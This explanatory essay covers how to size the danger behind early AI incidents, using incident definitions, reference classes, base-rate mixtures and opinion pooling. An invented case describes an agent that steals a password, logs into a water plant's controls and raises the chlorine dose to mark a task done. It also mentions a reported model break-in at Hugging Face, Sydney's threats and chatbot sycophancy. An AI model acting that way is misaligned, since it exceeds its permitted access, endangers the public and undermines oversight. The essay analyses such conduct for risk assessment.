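# How to Judge the Size of the Danger an Early AI Incident Reveals

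## What it means to size an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system leads to harm. Most incidents are of a familiar kind, such as a driverless car hitting something, a lawyer filing a brief full of invented cases, or a fraudster cloning a voice. Occasionally, a system fails in a way that nobody has seen outside a laboratory, but does only modest damage. The failure might come from a fault that a patch removes in an afternoon, or it might be an early sign of a civilizational hazard, a danger that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently disable its institutions. Sizing an incident means estimating the danger behind the failure, rather than adding up the harm the incident did.

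In an invented case, a water utility uses an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to take actions on a computer) to schedule maintenance at its treatment plants. The agent is only allowed to draft work orders. One night it falls behind, finds an engineer's password in an old file, logs into a plant's control system and raises the chlorine dose so it can mark a disinfection task as done. An engineer from another department, who is in the building by chance, notices the chlorine reading and disconnects the agent, and none of the extra chlorine reaches customers.

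### Harm done, harm possible and the chance of a repeat

People who argue about an event like this are often answering different questions. The realized harm, meaning the damage the incident did, is close to zero. The potential severity, meaning the damage the same failure could do in other plausible circumstances, is high, because a whole town might have drunk the water if the building had been empty. The probability that the failure recurs at a larger scale depends on facts that can't be learned from the incident alone, such as how many utilities run similar agents, how often the agents go looking for passwords, and how many plants have a separate controller that would refuse an unsafe dose. A manager who points out that nobody fell ill is reporting the realized harm, and a columnist who describes a poisoned city is reporting the potential severity, but neither has given any information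 about the probability of a larger failure.

Some hospitals already rate actual severity, potential severity and probability separately. Under the Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix*, a method that began at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, staff rate an actual injury by the patient's true condition and a close call by a reasonable worst case. The Center's *Matrix example* applies this to a patient who falls and strikes their head on a hard object. The actual severity is minor, but the potential severity is catastrophic because experience with similar falls shows that such a blow could have been lethal. The higher of the two ratings normally stands. The evaluator then rates the probability and, unsure whether it is "occasional" or "uncommon", picks "occasional" to be conservative. According to the guidance, this last step is usually the most subjective.

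Hospital evaluators have a long record of falls to draw on, but nobody has a long record of AI agents interfering with waterworks, so most of the disagreement is about the third quantity, the probability of a bad repeat. Suppose two analysts agree about what happened and that a bad repeat would cost $10 billion, but one puts the chance at 1 in 100 per year and the other at 1 in 100,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected loss of $100 million a year for the first analyst and $100,000 for the second, a thousandfold difference.

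Potential severity is also hard to judge, because almost any fault ends in catastrophe if the assessor can assume enough bad luck. The hospital method limits this by basing the worst case on the harm that similar falls have caused. Past cases are a weak guide to a new kind of failure, so the assessor needs to spell out the "other plausible circumstances" by specifying which plant is involved, which safeguards are missing, and who makes which further errors.

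### Which events count

Someone has to record an incident before anyone can size it, and the main definitions differ on what to record. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out five grades for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that many governments look to for common standards. Three grades are for actual harm and two for potential harm.

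| OECD grade | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | The result is a death or serious harm to health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of those rights or laws; or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
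| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may strain or exceed its own capacity to cope |
| AI hazard | The event could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | The event could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |

Under this scheme, a near miss is a hazard. A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but could have done much more if circumstances had been slightly different. Perset and Aranda add that each jurisdiction may define seriousness differently, and that several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

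The scheme has two gaps when used to size an incident. It doesn't attach a probability to "plausibly", so a one-in-ten danger and a one-in-a-million danger can share a grade. The top grades also have no upper limit. A hazard is serious if it could plausibly kill one person or cause a country to collapse, so the grade doesn't separate an ordinary fatal accident from a civilizational hazard. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) made the five grades a mandatory field on a proposed reporting form. Some of the form's 29 criteria bear indirectly on recurrence, such as how widely the system is used and how autonomous it is, but none covers how likely the failure is to happen again.

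The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI harms, uses a broader definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The OECD would call near harm a hazard instead. The guide counts an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Editors record a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if a built-in safeguard detects the abnormal movement and shuts the robot down. They record dangers that have not yet produced an event separately, as "issues", and normally do not count test failures that stay inside testing as incidents.

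Small changes to the waterworks story move it in and out of the two sets of records:

| What happens after the agent raises the dose | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer from another department cuts it off | Hazard, probably serious | Incident (near harm) |
| The plant's own controller refuses the command, as designed | Hazard, if the controller could plausibly have failed | Usually not an incident |
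| The whole episode takes place in a simulated plant during testing | Hazard, if the agent could plausibly do the same in a real plant | Normally not an incident, perhaps an issue |
| The engineer arrives late and forty people fall ill | Incident, serious if anyone is badly hurt | Incident |

The agent behaves identically in every row. The rows differ in who was nearby, how the plant was built, and whether the water was real. Those facts matter to the estimate (a working controller is reassuring about plants that have one), but they mostly describe the surroundings, and a tally of incidents mixes them up with facts about the agent. The classification can also depend on money, because Perset and Aranda count an organisation's financial losses as harm to property. If the utility in the first row spends $50,000 flushing its pipes, the hazard becomes an incident.

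News coverage also limits which events are counted, because the OECD's incident monitor omits any event that no newspaper reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, and then sort the individual articles about each event. If the models first label an event an incident but then label two of its three articles hazards, the event becomes a hazard.

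*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds the same split, with most policy definitions requiring realized harm and others including harm that could have happened. It lists as unsolved how to distinguish an incident from a near miss, and whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. The answer to the second question determines whether anyone can calculate a recurrence rate.

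### Two ways to get the size wrong

An analyst over-sizes an incident by estimating the danger behind it as larger than the evidence available at the time supports, and under-sizes it by estimating the danger as smaller. Someone who gave a disaster a 5% chance may have judged it exactly right even if it didn't happen.

Over-sizing wastes effort, since engineers can spend a year guarding against the wrong failure instead of the right one. It also produces bad laws, which can remain in force long after the scare that prompted them. The people who raised the alarm lose credibility that they may need for the next one. Under-sizing can do far more harm, because at worst it allows a preventable disaster. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the choice between the two an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective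 measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in a European Environment Agency volume, examines 88 cases that critics had described as needless health or environmental regulation. It classifies four as false alarms: the 1976 swine flu response in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. The harm from the four false alarms was mainly economic, though the swine flu response also caused some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

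The count does not fully support that conclusion. The study counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later science showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. This excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no regulator acted on it, even though many parents did and left their children unvaccinated. Also, four in 88 is the share of false alarms among cases critics complained about, not among all precautions. The study is good evidence that lists of regulatory overreaction are unreliable, but it does not give a general rate of false alarms.

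The two errors rarely cost the same. Suppose a disaster with probability *p* would cost *L*, and a precaution costing *C* would remove a fraction *e* of that probability. On expected cost alone, the precaution is worth taking when *e* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If the precaution costs $10 million, the disaster would cost $10 billion, and the precaution removes the risk entirely, it is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1%. So when the possible loss is very large, a small probability can justify acting. But the formula can also be abused, because a large enough *L* will justify nearly anything if nobody questions *p* or *e*, and these are the numbers with the least evidence behind them when the kind of failure is new.

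### "Warning shot" as a conclusion

People often call an incident short of catastrophe a "warning shot" when they take it as evidence of a much larger danger to come. The essayist Gwern Branwen objects to the term in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

Branwen argues that calling an event a "warning shot" implies that nothing bad happened that time; otherwise people would call it a shooting or a disaster. Such an event can always be dismissed as a minor bug that engineers quickly fixed. Someone who promises to worry about AI once there is a warning shot has therefore promised only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. Branwen's main example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The threats were funny because the chatbot could not carry them out. People made memes of the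 behaviour, and Microsoft patched it. Branwen expects AI systems' early attempts at deception to usually look like this, clumsy and even endearing. Similarly, some people see the Cold War's nuclear near misses as a run of luck, while others see them as proof that the danger was overblown, since no war followed.

Disputes of this form continue. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that many people called the event a warning shot, while some readers quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* dismissed it as marketing.

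Branwen is right about the word, but the event can still be informative. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If break-ins like the one at the waterworks are five times as likely in a world where AI agents pose a severe danger as in a world where they do not, someone who gave the severe danger a 1% probability should raise it to about 5%, and someone who began at 0.01% should move to about 0.05%. Both have the same evidence, but only the first is likely to start talking about warning shots. People can also avoid the circularity by writing down in advance which observation would change their minds, and by how much.

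How much an incident changes people's minds can differ from how much it should. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists properties that help an event work as a warning, including being timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. Only unexpectedness has much to do with evidence, because people learn nothing from an event they fully expected. A visceral, sudden event may reveal very little, while important evidence may appear only as a line in a log file.

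### What evidence there is

The most direct evidence comes from investigating the incident itself. Investigators can use logs and reruns to learn whether the agent searched for the password or stumbled on it, whether it does the same thing again under the same instructions, and what stopped it. Logs and reruns are much less useful for judging what would happen at a plant with weaker safeguards.

Other industries have longer records than AI, and their statistics can show whether frequent small incidents go along with rare large ones. Experiments on near misses can show how people misread good luck. AI has little of this evidence so far. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, although mature high-risk fields collect theirs routinely. Using a severity scale, two analysts can rate the same features of an event and see where they disagree, but they can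 also agree on a rating that is wrong. Past threats that were exaggerated or overlooked can show which way officials, companies and campaigners tend to err, but not whether they are erring now.

None of these supplies the starting probability, the 1% or the 0.01%. Analysts get that from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class, the set of past cases with which they compare the new one. They could group the waterworks agent with software bugs, nearly all of which do little harm, or with failures of industrial control systems, employees who abuse a stolen password, or the first accidents of new technologies. Each of these classes gives a different base rate.

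## Why reference classes disagree and how to reason across them

A case can belong to several classes with different base rates, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. The Victorian logician John Venn explained it with an imaginary John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty survive another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 cancer patients do. Each figure is correct for its own group, so checking the figures won't show which one to use for Smith.

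### Narrow classes and crossing classes

Venn advised preferring the class that shares the most attributes with the case, as long as it has enough members to give stable statistics. This works when each class contains the next, like men, men of thirty, and men of thirty with cancer, but not when the classes only partly overlap. Suppose a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten English visitors but helps nine in ten visitors with tuberculosis. An English patient with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, and neither group is narrower than the other. A doctor would probably give more weight to the tuberculosis than to the nationality, but Venn pointed out that this preference comes from medical knowledge. The two statistics alone are compatible with nearly all such patients dying or nearly all recovering.

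The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach turned similar advice into a rule that we should use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule doesn't settle the Madeira case, where two classes conflict and nobody has figures for their overlap. Most philosophers have followed Reichenbach in drawing no conclusion in such cases, though Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that an inference is still possible. The waterworks agent is a crossing case too, because its failure was both a software fault and a misuse of someone else's password, and nobody has statistics on failures that are both.

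Reliable statistics also require many cases when the outcome is rare. If a catastrophe follows a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So 300 harmless cases can't rule out a rate of just under 1 in 100, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases. Software engineers can count that many bugs, but there are far fewer early failures of AI agents at waterworks to count, so even the narrowest class with reliable statistics is often very wide.

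The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every interpretation of probability faces some version of the reference class problem, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as a physical tendency has to say which features of the setup produce the tendency. Someone who thinks of it as a degree of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then has no guidance on which beliefs to hold. If they add a rule that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to choose which frequencies to use. Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. The chance of disaster given a software fault and the chance given a stolen password are then different quantities that don't contradict each other, but a manager still has to decide which of them to act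 on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case (2023)* accepts Hájek's point and concludes that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs.

The problem is smaller for someone who makes many predictions. Venn observed that an insurer could charge English tuberculosis patients by either table and come out right on average, at least until customers noticed which classification gave them a lower price. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* makes a similar argument for machine learning. It argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but can't solve it for an individual case, which is what a new kind of AI failure usually is.

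### The outside view

Psychologists came to reference classes through practical problems. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a new school curriculum and asked everyone to write down how long the job would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. The team then asked one member, an expert on curriculum development, how long similar groups had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also rated the present team slightly below average, despite having written down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

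Kahneman called the first kind of estimate the inside view, because the forecaster starts from the details of the case and imagines how events will unfold. To take the outside view, the forecaster ignores most of those details and asks how similar cases turned out. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The curriculum story illustrates the outside view but doesn't prove its worth, and Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that its accuracy in that instance "was surely a fluke". The general case for the outside view is only that a properly chosen class indicates roughly where the answer lies, and the forecaster can then adjust for what is known about the particular case.

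Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting, described in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006). The forecaster picks a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and places the new project in the distribution. The class for British roads had 172 completed projects, and 80% of them overran their budgets by no more than 32%. A planner who wants at most a 20% risk of overrun therefore adds 32%, turning a £100 million estimate into £132 million, while one who accepts a 50% risk adds 15%. When consultants applied the equivalent rail figures to a proposed Edinburgh tram line, the promoter's total of about £320 million became £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million for a 20% risk.

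The method has much less data to draw on when the danger is new. Forecasters can measure the cost overrun on every finished road, but very few failures of any technology end in catastrophe. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes without precedent, and that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. The method also earned its reputation by correcting planners' consistent underestimates of cost, whereas someone judging the danger an AI incident reveals could overestimate or underestimate it.

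Even for ordinary projects, choosing a reference class takes judgement; *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says it "involves both art and science". In a later interview, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised picking more than one class. If their statistics agree, the forecast is probably about right; otherwise, the forecaster has more thinking to do.

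### Reference class tennis

Different reference classes give different statistics for AI, and each side of the argument tends to choose the class that suits it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people should forecast the distant future by finding a class of similar cases rather than by visualizing what will happen. According to *Inside outside view*, a summary of the dispute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which one side cites a class where nearly everything turned out fine and the other cites one full of disasters. *The Outside View isn’t magic* describes the same problem with single examples, where opponents argue over whether a given case belongs in the class.

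Hanson and Yudkowsky draw different lessons from the same experiments. In one, students who pictured their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while students who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Hanson takes results like this as a general warning against detailed scenarios. Yudkowsky thinks they show only that the outside view works when a forecaster has a dozen or so past cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. Christmas shopping meets that condition, but the first accident with a new kind of machine probably doesn't. If it doesn't, picking one reference class from a hundred candidates comes close to assuming the conclusion.

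Yudkowsky's condition is a useful test, but an outside view that fails it doesn't make the inside view any better. A detailed story about how an agent's password theft leads to a national disaster has no track record either. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by an experienced forecaster, traces the problem to the choice of class, which depends on a person's model of how the world works. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer might look up North Korean men of 37, and a political scientist might look up dictators. Adding more relevant details eventually narrows the class to dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi, which has one member. The essay recommends consulting several models instead of searching for the correct one. In the discussion below it, a reader suggests giving each class a weight, and the essay's author replies that weights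 are better than nothing but that a causal understanding of the subject helps more. Both can be right, because analysts have to rely mainly on causal understanding to set the weights.

### Giving each class a weight

An analyst who doesn't know which class applies can include several of them in one estimate. The formula is

P(catastrophe) = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*b*ₖ

where each *b* is the base rate in one class, each *w* is the analyst's probability that this base rate is the right one for the new failure, and the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call the result a mixture. A weight is not the probability that the incident "belongs" to the class, because the waterworks failure belongs to several. It is the probability that failures of this kind turn out as badly, and as often, as the members of that class did.

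The following example, including its classes and numbers, is invented. It concerns the chance that a new kind of failure leads to a catastrophe within ten years.

| Class (invented) | Weight | Base rate | Weight × base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software faults | 0.70 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0007% |
| Failures of industrial control systems | 0.25 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.025% |
| Early failures of a very dangerous technology | 0.05 | 1 in 10 | 0.5% |
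| Total | 1.00 | | about 0.53% |

The analyst is 95% sure that the third class is the wrong comparison, but that class supplies 95% of the total. Two people who agree on almost everything can therefore reach very different estimates. Someone who drops the third class and redistributes its weight proportionally among the others gets about 0.027%, a twentieth as much. An argument about whether the incident is "really" just a bug, which concerns the 0.70 weight, hardly affects the estimate. The estimate depends mainly on whether the third weight is 5%, 0.5% or zero, and on where the figure of 1 in 10 came from.

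New evidence changes the weights through Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the probability of the evidence under that class, then divides by the sum so that the weights again add up to 1. Suppose investigators rerun the agent and find that it looks for passwords whenever it falls behind schedule, a finding ten times as likely under the third class as under either of the others. The weights 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.70, 0.25 and 0.50. Dividing by their sum, 1.45, gives about 48%, 17% and 34%. The probability of catastrophe rises from 0.53% to about 3.5%, although the first class still has the largest weight. If the reruns had instead produced something ten times less likely under the third class, its weight would have fallen to about 0.5% and the probability of catastrophe to about 0.08%.

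If an analyst gives every reference class equal weight, splitting one class can change the answer. For example, counting "software bugs" and "configuration errors" separately reduces the weight on every other class. Treating classes that draw on the same past events as independent evidence counts those events twice. Since nobody can list every possible class, it is sensible to reserve some weight for the possibility that none of the listed classes fits.

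### Averaging classes and averaging people

The mixture is a weighted arithmetic mean. Many forecasters prefer a geometric mean for combining probabilities, and for the numbers above the choice makes an enormous difference. A weighted geometric mean raises each rate to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

(1/100,000)^0.70 × (1/1,000)^0.25 × (1/10)^0.05 = 10^(−3.5 − 0.75 − 0.05) = 10^(−4.3)

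The geometric mean is about 0.005%, a hundredth of the arithmetic mean. It in effect averages the number of zeros in the rates, so the 70% weight on a rate of 1 in 100,000 lowers the result a lot. Strictly, we should also take the geometric mean of the probabilities of no catastrophe and rescale the two results to add up to 1, but the correction is negligible with numbers this small.

The arithmetic mean is correct when the uncertainty is about which class applies. If 100,000 failures look just like this one to the analyst, and the weights are accurate, then 70,000 of them have the lowest rate and produce about one catastrophe, 25,000 produce 25, and the remaining 5,000 produce 500. The total matches the arithmetic mean, at about 526 catastrophes or 0.53% of the failures, while the geometric mean would give five.

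Combining several people's opinions is a different problem, and there the geometric mean has serious defenders. Its main advantage is that the result is the same whether people update on new evidence before or after their opinions are combined. Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%, and then evidence arrives that is ten times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. If each expert updates first, they arrive at about 9% and 53%, and the arithmetic mean is 31%. Averaging first and then updating gives 37%. The geometric mean of the experts' odds gives 25% in either order. Philosophers call this property external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that without it, somebody could manipulate a group's conclusion by choosing when to disclose a fact.

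The mixture formula doesn't have this fault, because its weights change with the evidence. If exactly one of the two experts is right and nobody knows which, the weight of the expert who said 10% goes up, because the evidence was less surprising to that expert, and the answer is 37% in both orders. The fault arises only when the weights stay fixed, as they do when they represent competence or an equal vote.

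Dietrich and List relate the choice of rule to what the people know. They consider arithmetic (or "linear") pooling defensible as a fair procedure. For any question with more than two possible states of the world, it is the only method that preserves unanimous opinions and makes the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. On grounds of accuracy, they favour geometric pooling when everyone has seen the same information but interprets it differently. When each person has private information, they favour multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them, because separate pieces of evidence should accumulate. Two people who began at 50% and each reached 90% from independent evidence have combined odds of 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. Likewise, if several analysts each hold separate evidence that an incident is harmless, the group should be less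 worried than any one of them. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that an arithmetic mean of different forecasts is under-confident, meaning it stays too close to the middle.

No rule has every desirable property. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) observes that geometric and linear pooling have opposite strengths and weaknesses. Geometric pooling fails a basic requirement. If A and B can't both happen, the probability of "A or B" should be the same whether the group adds the two probabilities before or after pooling. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula can satisfy both this requirement and external Bayesianity, but it also mentions critics who see no reason why a group's probabilities should behave like one person's. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, show that geometric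 pooling matches the ideal Bayesian answer, in which an observer treats everyone's stated probability as evidence, but only under restrictive conditions.

The best way to pool forecasts also depends on how they are scored. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a result by Neyman and Roughgarden that pairs each proper scoring rule with its own pooling rule, which guarantees the biggest improvement over trusting a random expert. Squared error goes with the arithmetic mean and the logarithmic score with the geometric mean. Forecasters who recommend the geometric mean of odds as a default also cite tests on large sets of public predictions, where it did better than the arithmetic mean. Those tests are good evidence about everyday questions but provide little evidence about events with a probability of 1 in 1,000, because it takes thousands of resolved questions to score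 such forecasts properly.

On the other side, *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. The essay defends the arithmetic mean, and it is right for that situation, which is like not knowing which reference class applies. With rates as far apart as those in the table, the geometric mean is also very sensitive to differences that nobody can measure. If the rate for ordinary software faults were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the geometric result would fall by a factor of more than 100, while the arithmetic result would stay at 0.53%.

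A group can use the two rules together. Each analyst first mixes the reference classes arithmetically, and the group then pools the analysts' totals. In another invented example, three analysts reach totals of 0.08%, 0.53% and 2%. The arithmetic mean is 0.87% and the geometric mean is 0.44%. The two means now differ by a factor of two instead of a hundred, because each analyst has already allowed for being wrong about the class.

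### The threshold for acting

Whether such gaps matter depends on the decision. The earlier rule was to take a precaution when the probability times the loss averted, *e* × *p* × *L*, exceeds its cost *C*. It comes from comparing the expected cost of doing nothing, *p* × *L*, with that of acting, *C* + (1 − *e*) × *p* × *L*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

In the earlier example, a fully effective $10 million precaution against a $10 billion catastrophe breaks even when the catastrophe's probability is 0.1%. The arithmetic answer of 0.53% is above that threshold, and at that probability the precaution would prevent an expected loss of about $53 million. The geometric answer of 0.005% is far below it, with an expected saving of only $500,000. The two rules therefore lead to opposite decisions from the same weights and base rates. Here the uncertainty is about which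 reference class applies, so the analyst should follow the arithmetic rule.

The weaker precaution, with its threshold of 1%, isn't worth taking at an estimate of 0.53%, but it would be after the reruns that raised the estimate to 3.5%. When reruns could change the decision like this, it is often best to do them first, provided the results arrive before the next failure.

### Whether a small weight can justify any fear

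One objection to the mixture is that anyone can win the argument by inventing a frightening class and giving it a small weight. If the other two classes keep the same proportions as before, the third needs a weight of only about 0.7% to push the total past the 0.1% threshold. Few people would feel confident that a comparison has less than a 0.7% chance of being apt, so a determined pessimist can nearly always exceed the threshold.

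Changing to the geometric mean doesn't solve this. If the loss is $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the threshold probability for the same $10 million precaution falls to one in a million, and even 0.005% is fifty times that.

A better defence is to demand evidence for the base rate as well as for the weight. If the third class's rate had been 1 in 100, the total would have been about 0.08% and the precaution would have failed the test. Rates like 1 in 10 often come from classes that somebody assembled by outcome. For example, "technologies whose early accidents foreshadowed a disaster" has a rate of 100% by definition, and "scares that came to nothing" has a rate of zero. To get a meaningful rate, the analyst has to define the class by features visible at the time of the first failure and count all its members, including the forgotten ones. No such count exists for a civilizational hazard,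 because no technology has yet destroyed a civilization capable of keeping records. The analyst then has to get the rate from a causal argument or by extrapolating from smaller events, and should say so.

The weight given to a reference class should also change with the evidence. A class that implies a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe usually implies earlier signs too, such as similar failures at other sites or safeguards that fail under testing. If those signs don't appear, Bayes' rule lowers the weight. In the invented example, a single tenfold update in the reassuring direction was enough to bring the total below the threshold. Anyone who proposes a reference class, whether alarming or reassuring, should therefore say what they expect to see next.

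Precautions can also belong to reference classes with frightening outcomes. Suppose an analyst gives a 1% weight to a class in which one precaution in ten backfires and causes $10 billion of damage. That adds $10 million to the precaution's expected cost, which doubles it and raises the threshold for taking the precaution from 0.1% to 0.2%. An analyst who counts remote dangers for only one option, acting or not acting, will always favor the other.

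Setting very small weights to zero is reasonable for dangers that nobody can connect to the incident by any plausible mechanism, since no one has time to evaluate them all. But a weight of zero stays at zero whatever happens, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the evidence. Three successive findings, each ten times as likely under the alarming class, would raise a weight of 0.1% to about 50%, while an analyst who started at zero would still be comparing the failure with ordinary software faults.

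## Which past events AI failures are compared with

Analysts mostly compare new kinds of AI failure with software and security faults, accidents in complex industrial systems, harms that build up over years, the spread of earlier general-purpose technologies, or the arrival of a capable adversary. Each of these would get a weight in the mixture formula. The waterworks agent has something in common with all of them, so it is more useful to work out what would follow a first incident if a given comparison were apt, and then look for it, than to ask which comparison is correct.

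### Software and security faults

Much of the waterworks failure was an ordinary security lapse. Somebody left a password in an old file, and the control system accepted it from a program that should not have had access. Security engineers would apply "least privilege", the rule that each user and program gets only the access its task requires. The utility could block this particular route overnight by changing the password.

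The best-known precedent is the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program to gauge the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread much faster than he intended, and it overwhelmed about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT analysed it overnight. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University was officially announced five weeks later. The team had four part-time workers, and a working international network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recounts that in the meantime worms did billions of dollars of damage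 and 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites. So an analyst who treats an AI failure as a security fault should expect more failures, some larger than the first, and defences that take years to catch up.

The comparison works better for the plant than for the agent. An engineer who fixes a flaw in a program can check that the fix worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI development, point out that AI companies usually can't do this. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that companies retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without learning what caused it. Their example is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after a series of high-profile cases that ended in psychosis and suicide.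 Changing the password at the waterworks likewise leaves the agent no less ready to look for another.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce accidents however well people manage them. He attributed these "normal accidents" to complexity, which means that parts interact in ways the operators can't foresee, and tight coupling, which means that a disturbance passes from part to part before anyone can step in. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, stresses that such accidents can happen when no component has failed, and that people who discuss AI routinely overlook this. At the waterworks, the archive kept a file, the login system accepted a valid password and the controller obeyed a command, all as designed.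 But the agent exceeded its instructions, which most people would call a component failure.

If the comparison is apt, each accident will come from a new combination of events, so later accidents won't look much like the first, and fixing one component will prevent few of them. Their size will depend on how much is connected. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of a highly optimized global supply chain, where a minor disruption could cause a system-wide collapse. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) lists tail risks among the hallmarks of complex systems, so a few rare events can account for much of the total loss. An analyst who averages the losses from the first dozen small accidents will therefore probably get too low a figure.

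People can easily call a failure a normal accident without showing that it was one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that anyone who applies Perrow's account to a particular AI deployment has to describe the interactions involved. Investigators could test whether the account fits the waterworks incident by putting the agent in a simple simulated plant with one password and one valve. If the agent still raises the dose, complexity wasn't the main cause.

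People also disagree about how society should respond to a normal accident. Perrow thought it might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that society may reasonably prefer to bear the accidents, and should treat those it can understand as "a gift" because they prompt better defences. The Morris worm fits that description well, since it did little damage and its author was easy to question, but Perrow's theory doesn't imply that the next accident will be as mild.

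### Harms that build up

Some dangers never produce a decisive event. The philosopher Adam Bales describes one in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). In his scenario, AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance and lower wages. These harms make each other worse, and together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. For instance, a public that has stopped believing official messages is harder to protect after an attack on its water supply. Bales assumes that no AI pursues a goal without limit, that no single actor dominates the world, and that change stays slow enough for people to follow.

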